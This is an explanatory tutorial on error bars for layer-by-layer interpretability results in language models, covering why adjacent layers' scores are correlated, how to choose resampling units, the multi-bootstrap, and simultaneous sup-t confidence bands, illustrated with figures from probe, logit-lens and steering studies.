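# Statistical uncertainty for layer-by-layer interpretability results

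## What a layer profile is and why its points are not independent

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network gets from its input to its output. In much of the work on language models, the networks behind chatbots, a researcher measures one quantity at every layer, plots the values against depth and draws conclusions from the shape of the curve, for example that information about sentiment becomes available halfway up or that an intervention works best at layer 22. This curve is called a layer profile. It has anywhere from a dozen to eighty points, and neighbouring points mostly rise and fall together, partly because of how these models work and partly because of how researchers test them. The usual error bars and p-values often assume that each point is a separate measurement.

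### Layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vector through a stack of layers (or blocks). Google's Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and uses vectors of 2,304 numbers, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given text.

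A layer does not replace the vector that reaches it. It computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the vector after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + block_ℓ(h(ℓ − 1)),

where h(0) is the token's starting vector. The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel between layers, in which information persists until some later layer actively deletes it. So the activations at layer 15 are those at layer 14 plus one update.

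The update also tends to be small. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) pointed out that training usually penalises large weights, which favours many slight changes over a few big ones. The post also describes one exception, the first layer, which transforms the input abruptly before the smooth progress begins.

### Three kinds of result

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer to recover some property of the text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Bürger and colleagues, who fitted a linear classifier to the activations of Llama-3-8B at layer 12 to separate true statements from false ones, with 94% accuracy. A good score shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but not whether the model uses it.

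Fitting a separate probe at each layer gives a probe accuracy curve. One curve in *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) shows accuracy on sentiment in a 12-layer model. It rises from 80.9% at layer 0 to 82.2% at layer 4 and peaks at 84.7% at layer 8, followed by 84.4%, 84.0% and 84.4% through the last layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a curve with the same general shape for a 70-billion-parameter model on a different task. Accuracy there is 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

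The logit lens, introduced by nostalgebraist, gives a similar curve without any training. A model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. Billa used this to measure accuracy at each layer, defined as the share of prompts for which the correct token has the highest score. For simple sums such as "2 + 5 =" in Gemma-2-2B, accuracy is zero up to layer 19, then rises from 0.264 at layer 21 to 0.686 at layer 23 and falls to 0.573 at layer 25, the last layer.

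A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the residual stream to push the output one way, whereas probes and the logit lens only observe. Billa built such vectors as a difference of means. For sums, Billa averaged the activations over 74 prompts whose answer is "9" and subtracted the average over 546 other prompts. Billa then added the result to the residual stream of those other prompts at one layer and recorded how much the probability of "9" went up. Repeating this at every layer gives a steering scan. The effect can depend heavily on the layer. When Billa steered Gemma-2-2B with a vector pointing towards "Paris" at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but the same treatment at layer 13 had no effect.

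Scans take a lot of compute, so researchers look for a profile that takes less and predicts the scan's results. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a full scan takes 110 steered runs. A score that takes little compute picks a single layer, which needs only 5 runs. For one way of building the vector, that layer gave a median of 89% of the improvement available at the best layer. The third kind of result is a rank correlation, the usual evidence that two profiles match. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, orders the layers by each of the two quantities and measures how well the orders agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Billa compared logit-lens accuracy with steering effect across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B and found values between 0.72 and 0.87 for five concepts, which are families of prompts such as arithmetic and geography.

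### The statistical vocabulary, and what n stands for

The standard error of an estimate is how much it would typically change if the researcher repeated the study on a fresh sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for an accuracy p on n test items. If a probe gets 80% of 500 items right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018.

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For an accuracy, it is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.765 to 0.835. This interval applies to a single layer, and a band meant to contain the whole curve at once has to be wider.

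The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is nothing to find, for example that a probe does no better than guessing. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

When no convenient formula exists, analysts often use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recompute the result. They repeat this many times and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Diera and Scherp (2026) resampled their test items this way in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*. For the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they report an accuracy of 0.98 ± 0.01 on antonym pairs and 0.74 ± 0.03 on synonym pairs.

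All of these tools need a number of independent observations, n, but what n refers to can easily change with layer profiles. In the standard error of an accuracy, n is the number of test items. In the textbook p-value for a rank correlation between two profiles, it is the number of layers. If the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B were independent observations, ρ would fall outside ±0.4 by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 0.72 would be close to conclusive; Billa indeed reports p-values below 0.001 for all five concepts. But layers of a single network can't be treated as independent draws, as test items can if the researcher collected them separately.

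### Why neighbouring points agree

The points are not independent partly because of the residual stream. Layer 15 holds what layer 14 held plus an update, so probes at the two layers read nearly the same information. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured correlations above 0.8 between successive steps of the stream even in the earliest layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, trace the strong correlation between probe scores at adjacent layers to the same additive design. If a researcher scored layer 14 on one set of items and layer 15 on another, the two accuracies would still be close.

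A study that covers many concepts or several models can use those, rather than layers, as its units of evidence. If there is only one curve, the analyst has to use an effective sample size smaller than the number of layers or resample in blocks of neighbouring layers.

Layers also agree because researchers almost always score them on the same items with the same labels. An ambiguous sentence is hard at every depth, and a wrong label counts as an error at each one, so an unlucky choice of items lowers the whole curve. Separate models share no residual stream, so comparing them removes that source of agreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that simple probes on different models still made errors that correlated at 0.28 on the same claims. Some of that correlation may come from similar training data rather than shared items, but it shows that errors can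 correlate without shared layers.

Testing every layer on the same items makes a profile look more precise than it is. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) describes probe performance as varying smoothly with depth, but a smooth curve can still be imprecise. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), the probe accuracies at five successive layers of GPT-OSS-20B are 0.696, 0.697, 0.696, 0.693 and 0.701, a range of 0.008. Each comes from the same 720 held-out items, which by Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 0.017. Five values with independent errors of that size would typically span about 0.04. The curve is smooth because the layers share their errors, and on a fresh set of 720 items all five accuracies might well be 0.02 higher or lower.

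Repeating the probe training does not reveal this uncertainty, because the five seeds behind those accuracies changed only the probe's starting values and the order of the training batches, while the split into training and test items stayed fixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same point about training curves, which plot a model's score on a fixed set of questions as training proceeds. The fluctuations in such a curve reflect noise in the model's answers but not noise from the choice of questions. The remedy is to redraw the items and recompute the entire profile from each draw, using the same items for every layer.

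Many quantities also rise with depth, whatever they measure. In *Steering Without Breaking*, sentiment accuracy increases with depth and then levels off in all four models, and Billa notes that logit-lens accuracy and steering effect both increase with depth. Two profiles that rise at every layer rank the layers in the same order, so their rank correlation is exactly +1, even if one comes from a sentiment probe in one model and the other from a steering scan for arithmetic in another. Unlike chance variation from the choice of test items, the trend is a real feature of both curves, so adding items or seeds will not remove it. An analyst who wants to claim a specific link between two profiles has to remove the trend first or show that the two agree better than other pairs of rising profiles do.

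### What correlation does to the 500-item example

Take the probe with 80% accuracy on 500 items, and suppose that the probe one layer up scores 82%. Had the two faced separate sets of 500 items, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.025, larger than the difference itself, and the p-value would be around 0.4. They faced the same items, though, and so the relevant formula is the one that Miller gives for two models on one set of questions, which applies equally to two layers:

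SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where r is the correlation, item by item, between being right at one layer and being right at the other. With r = 0.9 the standard error of the difference drops to 0.008. The gap of 0.02 is now two and a half standard errors wide, with a p-value near 0.01.

The item counts show why. A correlation of 0.9 means that the two probes disagree on only about 16 of the 500 items. To produce a gap of ten items, the upper layer must be right on 13 of these and the lower layer on 3. The other 484 items, which both probes get right or both get wrong, tell the analyst how hard the test is and nothing about which layer is better. Pairing removes them from the comparison. (The p-value holds only if the researcher chose the two layers before looking at the curve.)

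The same correlation makes the standard error of an average across layers too small if an analyst treats the layers as independent. Suppose that all 26 layers of a model score 0.80 on these 500 items and that every pair of layers has r = 0.9. Treating the 26 × 500 scores as 13,000 independent observations gives a standard error of 0.0035 for the average accuracy. The correct figure is 0.017, which is nearly five times as large and barely below the 0.018 for a single layer. The analyst could reduce it by adding items, but adding layers would hardly change it.

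Counting the layers that beat chance has the same problem. If each layer were an independent coin toss, the probability of a binary probe scoring above 50% at 20 layers in a row by luck would be about one in a million. If all the layers always landed on the same side of 50%, it would be one in two. The probability for real profiles falls somewhere between these figures, and the number of layers alone does not determine where.

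## Choosing what to resample: test items, seeds, concepts or models

Before computing an error bar, the analyst must decide which part of the study a repetition would change. Suppose a sentiment probe scores highest at layer 8 of a 12-layer model. A second team could collect new test sentences, retrain the probe, probe other concepts or pretrain the model again, and each would move the curve of scores across layers by a different amount. The resampling unit is whatever the analyst redraws or exchanges as a whole to imitate such a repetition.

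### Matching the unit to the claim

The right unit to resample depends on how general the claim is. The claim "This probe reads sentiment better at layer 8 than at layer 2" is about one trained probe on one model, so the analyst resamples only the test items. A claim about a way of training probes also has to hold for new training runs, so the analyst needs several seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). The claim "Concepts become readable halfway through the layers" requires a sample of concepts, and a claim about language models in general requires a sample of models.

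Resampling only test items is enough when a claim is about one network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela, a chess network with 15 layers. They overwrote the activations for one square of the board with those from a slightly altered position and measured how far the log odds of the best move fell. For the square where a piece would land two turns later, the average fall at layer 10 was 1.88 ± 0.04, where 0.04 is two standard errors across puzzles. They present this as an existence proof that a network can learn to look ahead. One network is enough for that, so puzzles are the right unit to resample. The ± 0.04 gives no information about whether a second training run of Leela would show the effect at layer 10, or at all.

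By contrast, Billa's rank correlations between logit-lens accuracy and steering effect cover five concepts at 26 layers. If the claim is that one profile predicts the other for concepts in general, the sample size is five.

Layers are rarely the right unit to resample. A profile of Gemma-2-2B normally includes all 26 layers, not a sample from a larger population, so their average has no sampling error from the choice of layers. A bootstrap over single layers would simulate a repeat of the study that cannot happen, in which the network has layer 14 twice and no layer 15. The fallback for a single curve is to resample blocks of neighbouring layers, which models the roughness of that curve and requires further assumptions.

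### Crossed and nested designs

Most studies vary more than one thing. In a crossed design, every seed is combined with every item, as when researchers test ten probes on the same 500 sentences. In a nested design, each unit has its own sub-units, as when they test each probe on a different set of 500 sentences.

For a crossed design, write the score of seed s on item i at one layer as

y(s, i) = μ + a(s) + b(i) + c(s, i).

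Here μ is the average over all possible seeds and items, a(s) is how much better than average this seed is, and b(i) is how much easier than average this item is. The interaction c(s, i) is what remains, such as an item that one seed happens to get right and another gets wrong. The mean over S seeds and N shared items then has variance

Var(mean) = σ²(seed)/S + σ²(item)/N + σ²(interaction)/(S × N).

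The item term does not contain S. A hard sentence lowers the scores for every seed, so averaging over seeds does not remove its effect.

For example, suppose probes have an average accuracy of 80%, so that a single right-or-wrong score has variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose also that the seeds' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.02 (variance 0.0004) and that the scores of two seeds on the same item correlate at about 0.5. The remaining variance then splits almost evenly into 0.080 for items and 0.0796 for the interaction. The standard error of the mean accuracy is as follows.

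| Seeds | 500 items | 2,000 items | 8,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

With 500 items, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.08/500) ≈ 0.0126, however many probes the researcher trains. Increasing the number of seeds from 25 to 100 barely lowers it, while increasing the number of items from 500 to 2,000 nearly halves it. In the top row, the number of seeds is the limit instead, and a single seed keeps the standard error at 0.02 or more even with unlimited items.

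As with the five GPT-OSS-20B seeds, the spread between seeds does not include item noise. In this example, the accuracies of 25 seeds on the same 500 items would have a standard deviation of about 0.024. Dividing by √25 gives a standard error of about 0.005, but the correct standard error is nearly three times as large.

If each seed had its own separate set of 500 items, the item term would be σ²(item)/(S × N), so adding seeds would shrink it too. With 25 seeds the standard error would be 0.005, but the researcher would need 12,500 items.

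The same formula applies to the difference between two layers, with the difference in scores in place of y. Pairing removes much of the item noise, so a researcher who only wants to compare layers often needs fewer items than the table indicates.

### Redrawing seeds and items together

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, devised a bootstrap that estimates the total error without separating the three terms. They pretrained BERT, a 12-layer language model from Google, 25 times. Each seed changed the model's initial weights and the order of its training text. Their multi-bootstrap works as follows:

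1. Draw 25 seeds with replacement from the 25 available.
2. Draw a test set of the original size with replacement from the original items.
3. Score every drawn seed on the drawn items, which are the same for all seeds, and average over seeds.
4. Repeat many times (1,000 in their examples) and use the spread of the averages as the uncertainty.

When resampling a layer profile, the analyst uses the same draw of seeds and items for every layer. Resampling requires no retraining if the analyst has stored every score by item, seed and layer.

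Sellam and colleagues distinguish paired from unpaired comparisons of two model versions. In a paired comparison, both versions start from the same pretrained models, and each draw uses the same seeds for both. If the versions come from separate pretraining runs, the comparison is unpaired, and the analyst draws seeds separately for each version but uses the same test items for both. A comparison between two layers of the same models is always paired. If several classifiers are trained on top of each pretrained model, the design is nested, and Sellam and colleagues average over the classifiers and resample only the pretrained models.

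Their main example measures gender bias as the correlation between how a model handles pronouns in sentences about 60 occupations and the real share of women in those occupations. They compared two ways of reducing that correlation by training on text with swapped pronouns, either briefly at the end of pretraining or throughout. The correlation was 0.256 with the brief treatment and 0.192 with the full one. Resampling only seeds gave a p-value of 0.005 for the difference, and resampling only occupations gave 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, which is weak evidence that the longer treatment is better.

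These figures allow a rough check of the variance formula. If the bootstrap differences are normally distributed, the three p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027 for seeds, 0.042 for occupations and 0.057 for both. The square root of the sum of the first two squared is 0.050, and the interaction and rounding can explain the gap between that and 0.057. The occupations contribute more variance than the 25 seeds, so even hundreds more pretraining runs would have left a standard error of roughly 0.04 on a difference of 0.064.

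The mathematical guarantee behind the method assumes many seeds as well as many items. Redrawing both seeds and items also counts the variance from their interaction about three times, because each score's weight is the product of two random counts. With 25 seeds and 500 items in the example above, this increases the standard error by only about 3%.

How much the pretraining seed matters depends on what is measured. In the 25 BERT models, accuracy on the pronoun task was 62.6 ± 1.2%, while the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs of a newer type of model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Probe scores on seven linguistic tasks followed much the same course in most runs. Answers to individual test questions agreed less well, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance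 agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that the seed term in the formula is small and the interaction term is large. Two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size.

This evidence is only indirectly relevant to layer profiles. Van der Wal and colleagues gave each probe a weighted mixture of all layers and learned the weights during training. The probe's score could stay the same across pretraining runs even if the information moved to different layers, so measuring how profiles vary between runs would require a separate probe at each layer.

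### What published intervals cover

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. For each type of probe, they trained 100 probes with different seeds, kept the probe with the lowest validation loss and reported its test error. They consider this selection the main source of uncertainty, since another 100 seeds would lead them to select a different probe.

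An ordinary bootstrap handles such a minimum badly. The best of 100 seeds appears in a resample with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 and is selected whenever it appears. About 63% of resamples therefore give exactly the same result, and the three best seeds together determine the result in 95% of resamples. Kramár and colleagues call the resulting intervals degenerate. They instead fit a smooth density to the 100 pairs of validation loss and test loss, draw 100 artificial pairs from it, and record the test loss of the pair with the lowest validation loss. They do this 20,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results.

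The resulting interval reflects variation across seeds but not across test items. Kramár and colleagues ran the language models they use for comparison once, without randomness, and the intervals for those models reflect only variation across test items. Both kinds of error bar appear in one figure, but readers can't use their overlap to judge whether a probe beats a language model. Leaving test-item variation out of the probes' intervals could matter for the smaller test sets. There were probably 61 harmless multi-turn conversations about security, because all the false-positive rates printed for them are multiples of 1/61. The selected probe wrongly flags 7 of the 61 (11.5%), with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, though these conversations carry little weight in the overall error. Kramár and colleagues also report that their best probes beat a linear probe in every resample,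 but they have shown this only for that test set.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measures how a probe's error falls as the model gets larger. Wu and Wei define error as one minus the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and fit it as A × N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters. They run each combination of model, task, probe type and number of training labels with three seeds. Each seed sets the training examples and, for one type of probe, the batch order. To get an interval for α, they resample each combination's three seeds with replacement, refit the curve, and repeat this 200 times.

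For probes that judge whether a statement is true, seven sizes of the Qwen2.5 model give α = 0.216, with a 90% seed interval from 0.205 to 0.225. That interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.006. Wu and Wei also report an ordinary regression standard error of 0.02, which measures how far the seven models scatter around the fitted line. Leaving out the largest or the smallest model lowers α to between 0.201 and 0.205, at or below the bottom of the seed interval. The seed interval is a reasonable estimate of how much α would change if Wu and Wei retrained the probes on the same seven models and tested them on the same 36,000 examples, but it is much too narrow for a claim about other models.

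Wu and Wei resample a different unit when the claim changes. They make 72 predictions of the error on a model one size larger and compare them with a baseline that repeats the error of the largest model so far. Because many predictions share models, Wu and Wei resample 36 groups, each a combination of probe type, task and model family. The predictions beat the baseline by 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 39. Treating the 72 predictions as independent would probably have made the interval narrower.

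Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, report a layer profile in which differences between seeds combine several sources of noise. One participant read about 250,000 words while scalp electrodes recorded brain activity (EEG). A decoder then tried to identify each word by matching half a second of EEG to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a separate decoder for the starting vectors and for each of the 32 layers, in two versions and with five seeds, 330 in all. Each seed set aside a different fifth of the text for testing. They did not fix the decoder's initial weights or batch order, so these also differed between any two runs.

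The simpler version, which sees one word's EEG at a time, beat chance by 11.8 ± 0.3 percentage points at layer 1 and 7.6 ± 0.4 at the last layer (± standard deviation over five seeds). Four of its five curves peak at layer 1 and the other at layer 2. Unlike the Gemini intervals for probes and the safety-probe intervals, this spread covers both new test passages and new training runs, but it does not separate their contributions. The five runs are also not fully independent, because any two share at least three quarters of their training text. Marquardt and colleagues used only one reader and one language model, so the spread does not measure variation across readers or models.

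### Items that come in clusters

Test items are often not separate draws either. Researchers write a template and fill in names, paraphrase each question several times or take many sentences from one document. If a probe fails on one version it will probably fail on the others. For clusters of m items whose scores correlate at ρ within a cluster, the effective number of items is

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

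If the 500 sentences come from 50 templates, ten from each, and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of sentences is 500/5.5 ≈ 91, and the standard error of an accuracy of 80% rises from 0.018 to 0.042. Resampling whole templates, with all their sentences, accounts for this correlation. Each template should also go entirely into the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe can score well on a test sentence by recognising its template.

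Several of the studies above have such clusters. The 720 sentences in the gender-bias example come from only 60 occupations. Sellam and colleagues resample occupations when they test for bias but individual sentences when they test accuracy, so they may underestimate the uncertainty in accuracy. Kramár and colleagues build one test set by applying a list of known jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards) to every attack prompt in another test set. Their formula for the language models' intervals treats the prompts as independent within and between the two sets.

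Items can belong to two kinds of cluster at once. One test set in Wu and Wei has 36,000 examples of harmful or harmless requests hidden in web pages, emails and other documents. The examples come from 1,800 pairs of requests, each placed in ten of 65 document templates. The analyst should resample the 1,800 pairs if the claim is about new requests. A claim about new kinds of document requires resampling templates instead, which reduces the sample size to 65. If the claim covers both, the analyst can resample pairs and templates together, as the multi-bootstrap does with items and seeds.

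### Why three to five units are too few to bootstrap

A bootstrap draws only from the observed values, so taking 20,000 resamples instead of 200 does not make up for having few seeds. Three seeds allow only ten different resamples, and five allow 126. With three seeds, a resample consists entirely of the lowest value with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval for the mean runs from the lowest value to the highest. If values are equally likely to fall above and below the true mean, all three fall on the same side in 25% of studies, and the nominal 95% interval then misses the true mean. With five normally distributed values, it still misses in roughly 16% of studies.

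The width of the interval also varies a lot from one repetition of a study to the next. With three seeds, the estimated standard deviation will lie between 0.23 and 1.73 times the true one in nine out of ten repetitions. With five seeds, the range is 0.42 to 1.54. A bootstrap of three values also understates the variance of their mean by a third on average. Wu and Wei combine many sets of three seeds, which makes the width of their intervals more stable but does not correct the understatement. Their intervals are probably about 18% too narrow, even as a measure of seed noise alone.

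Resampling training runs can also miss rare failures. At the largest size in *PolyPythias*, two of ten pretraining runs went wrong. A team that had trained only three of those ten would have had a 47% chance of seeing neither failure, and resampling the three good runs could not have produced one.

If the values are roughly normal, Student's t distribution gives a more accurate interval for the mean. It multiplies the standard error by 4.30 for three units and 2.78 for five, instead of 1.96. The same limits apply to concepts, where a hierarchical model can make better use of a small sample but requires an assumption about how concepts vary. Having few units also limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. A researcher with three seeds and 2,000 test items will often do best to plot all three curves, resample only the items, and limit the claim to those three runs.

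## Drawing an uncertainty band around a probe accuracy curve

After choosing what to resample, the analyst can draw the band with a whole-curve bootstrap, which involves redrawing the units many times, recomputing the accuracy at every layer from each draw, and measuring how much the resulting curves differ. The computation is short when the probes stay fixed. Most mistakes come from using the band to answer questions it was not designed for, such as whether one layer is better than another.

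### Redrawing the whole curve

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and tested all of them on the same 500 sentences. The bootstrap then works as follows:

1. Make a table with one row per sentence and one column per layer. Enter 1 if the probe at that layer classifies the sentence correctly and 0 if it does not.
2. Draw 500 rows with replacement.
3. Average each column of the drawn rows. This gives a new 32-point curve.
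4. Store the curve and repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times.

The standard deviation of the stored values at layer 14 is that layer's standard error, and the range of the middle 95% of the values is a confidence interval. If the unit is a template, a seed or a concept, the analyst draws all of that unit's rows together.

Each row contains a sentence's results at all 32 layers, so drawing whole rows preserves the correlation between layers. If the probes at layers 14 and 15 tend to fail on the same sentences, a draw with many of those sentences lowers the accuracy at both layers. The analyst does not have to assume how the correlation weakens with the distance between layers. Drawing separate sentences for each layer would still give the right standard error at each layer, but it would destroy this correlation, and comparisons between layers would lose the benefit of pairing.

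Machine-learning researchers use the same procedure to choose between versions of a model. In *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) store every version's predictions on held-out data, then resample the rows without retraining, drawing the same rows for every version. In their experiments on real data, the confidence intervals had the stated coverage or somewhat more. For a layer profile, the layers take the place of the versions.

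### Keeping the probes or refitting them

The probes stay fixed throughout the four steps above, so the band reflects the choice of test sentences but not the choice of training sentences. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the performance of the model a researcher has trained from the average performance over all training sets of the same size. Resampling test predictions is enough for a claim about the existing probes. A claim about how well a probe trained on 2,000 sentences can read a property at layer 14 also requires redrawing the training sentences and fitting new probes. With 2,000 draws and 32 layers, this takes 64,000 fits.

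A bootstrap draw contains many sentences more than once, which can inflate the probe's test accuracy. If the analyst draws first and then splits the draw at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, about 55% of the test sentences also appear in the training part, and the probe can score well on them through memorization. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) warns that training on a bootstrap draw and testing on the original data gives over-optimistic results, because the two overlap. To avoid this, the analyst can split the original sentences first and then redraw separately on each side, or train on the draw and test only on the sentences that were not drawn, about 37% of the total.

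Refitting also usually lowers the scores a little, because a draw from 2,000 training sentences contains only about 1,260 different ones. A band made from the percentiles of the refitted curves would therefore sit too low, so the analyst should centre the band on the original curve and use the draws only to set its width.

### From one layer to the whole curve

A pointwise band joins the 95% intervals of the separate layers. It is right for a layer that the researcher named in advance. A reader who scans the whole curve for bumps or dips needs a simultaneous band, which contains the entire true curve in 95% of repetitions of the experiment.

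Write â(ℓ) for the measured accuracy at layer ℓ, s(ℓ) for its bootstrap standard error and a*(ℓ) for the accuracy in one bootstrap draw. For each draw, the analyst finds the largest standardised deviation over all layers,

M = max over ℓ of |a*(ℓ) − â(ℓ)| / s(ℓ),

and takes c as the value that M stays below in 95% of draws. The simultaneous band is â(ℓ) ± c × s(ℓ).

This works because the true curve lies inside the band at every layer exactly when its largest standardised distance from the measured curve is at most c. The true curve is unknown, so the bootstrap treats the measured curve as the true one and each redrawn curve as a measured one.

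Statisticians call this the sup-t band. *Simultaneous Confidence Bands* (Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller, 2017) shows that it is the narrowest band with the required coverage among those that add and subtract a fixed multiple of the standard error. For a 95% band, the multiplier c has a lower limit of 1.96, which applies when errors are perfectly correlated across layers, because every layer's estimate is then off by the same number of standard errors. The upper limit comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error rate equally among the layers. With 32 layers, each gets 0.16%, and the limit is 3.16. With 80 layers, it rises only to 3.42.

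The table shows the intermediate cases for an accuracy of 80% on 500 sentences, assuming the errors are roughly normal and equally correlated between every pair of layers.

| Correlation between layers | Multiplier c | Half-width of the simultaneous band | Chance that the pointwise band contains the whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 0.056 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 3.03 | 0.054 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 2.54 | 0.045 | 83% |
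| 0.99 | 2.16 | 0.039 | 92% |
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.035 | 95% |

Even a correlation of 0.9 between layers brings the multiplier c only about halfway down to 1.96. In real profiles, neighbouring layers are usually more correlated than distant ones, so the analyst should compute c from the draws rather than guess it.

In every row of the table, the pointwise band misses the true curve at an average of 1.6 of the 32 layers. When the layers are independent, these misses are spread across most repetitions of the study. When the correlation between layers is 0.9, only 17% of repetitions have any misses, but those that do miss at about nine layers at once. A long stretch of curve outside a pointwise band is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

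Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller show how much the choice of band can matter, using the response of US industrial output to a rise in interest rates over 36 months. The 68% Bonferroni band includes zero in every month, but the sup-t band excludes zero from month 13 onwards, so the fall in output is detectable. A small increase in month 2 is significant in the pointwise band but not in the sup-t band.

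The Bonferroni band needs only the standard error at each layer. Hassler, Pohle and Zahn (2025), in *Simultaneous Inference Bands for Autocorrelations*, recommend it where correlations between the points are hard to estimate. Correlations between layers are hard to estimate from a handful of seeds. Readers can also use the Bonferroni method to convert a published figure. For a profile of about 30 layers, widening a pointwise 95% band by a factor of 1.6 gives a safe simultaneous band, provided that the original standard errors are sound.

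When accuracy is close to 100%, adding a multiple of the standard error can push the band above 100%. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller suggest instead taking the band's edges from percentiles of the stored curves, using the same two percentiles at every layer and moving them apart until 95% of the curves lie entirely inside. With fixed probes, this band stays between 0 and 100%.

### A band for the level is a poor test of the shape

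A simultaneous band supports statements about the accuracy itself, such as "no layer reaches 90%" or "accuracy is above 70% from layer 12 to layer 20". It is much less useful for deciding whether the curve rises. At a correlation of 0.9, most of the ± 0.045 in the table comes from sentences that raise or lower accuracy at all layers together, so a flat line might fit inside the band even though two layers differ by 0.02, which is 2.5 standard errors of their difference.

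To study the curve's shape, the analyst can subtract from each stored curve its average over the layers and draw a band for what remains. In this example, the standard error at each layer falls to less than a third of what it was, so the half-width falls from 0.045 to about 0.018 even though the multiplier rises to nearly 3.16. The new band shows which layers are better or worse than the average layer, but not the overall level of accuracy.

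### Comparing two curves

The same method can compare two profiles, such as those of a linear and a nonlinear probe, or of one probe before and after fine-tuning. If both profiles come from the same test sentences, the analyst computes both curves on each draw and stores their difference. The sup-t recipe then gives a band for the difference curve, and the two profiles differ at the layers where this band excludes zero.

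Checking whether two separate bands overlap is not a substitute for testing the difference between the accuracies, which can be significant even when the bands overlap. Suppose both accuracies at one layer have the same standard error and their 95% intervals just touch, so the accuracies are 3.92 standard errors apart. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.41 times the individual one, and the p-value is about 0.006. The intervals could overlap a good deal before the p-value rose to 0.05. If the two sets of results correlate at 0.9, a gap of 0.88 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level, even though the intervals overlap for more than three quarters of their length.

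For a layer chosen in advance, if two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level whatever the correlation between the estimates, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors. A gap between shorter bars does not guarantee significance. For independent estimates, bars of one standard error that just touch give a p-value of about 0.16.

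When two curves share no test items, as with a sentiment probe and an arithmetic probe, the analyst resamples the two test sets independently, and the difference has the larger standard error. Models with different numbers of layers need a common depth scale, so researchers often interpolate both curves to 101 equally spaced depths. Interpolation hardly changes the sup-t multiplier, since the added points contain no new information. A Bonferroni multiplier for 101 points would be 3.48, which would make the band needlessly wide.

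### A spread over folds: the misconception study

In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) tested whether language models encode the mistakes that students make in mathematics. They gave six models questions, each paired with one wrong answer, and trained probes at every layer to identify which of 23 misconceptions led to that answer. Their main score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the misconceptions, so a rare one counts as much as a common one. A misconception's F1 score combines the share of its cases that the probe finds with the share of the probe's guesses of that misconception that are correct. Guessing scores 0.043, and each model's best layer scores between 0.330 and 0.389.

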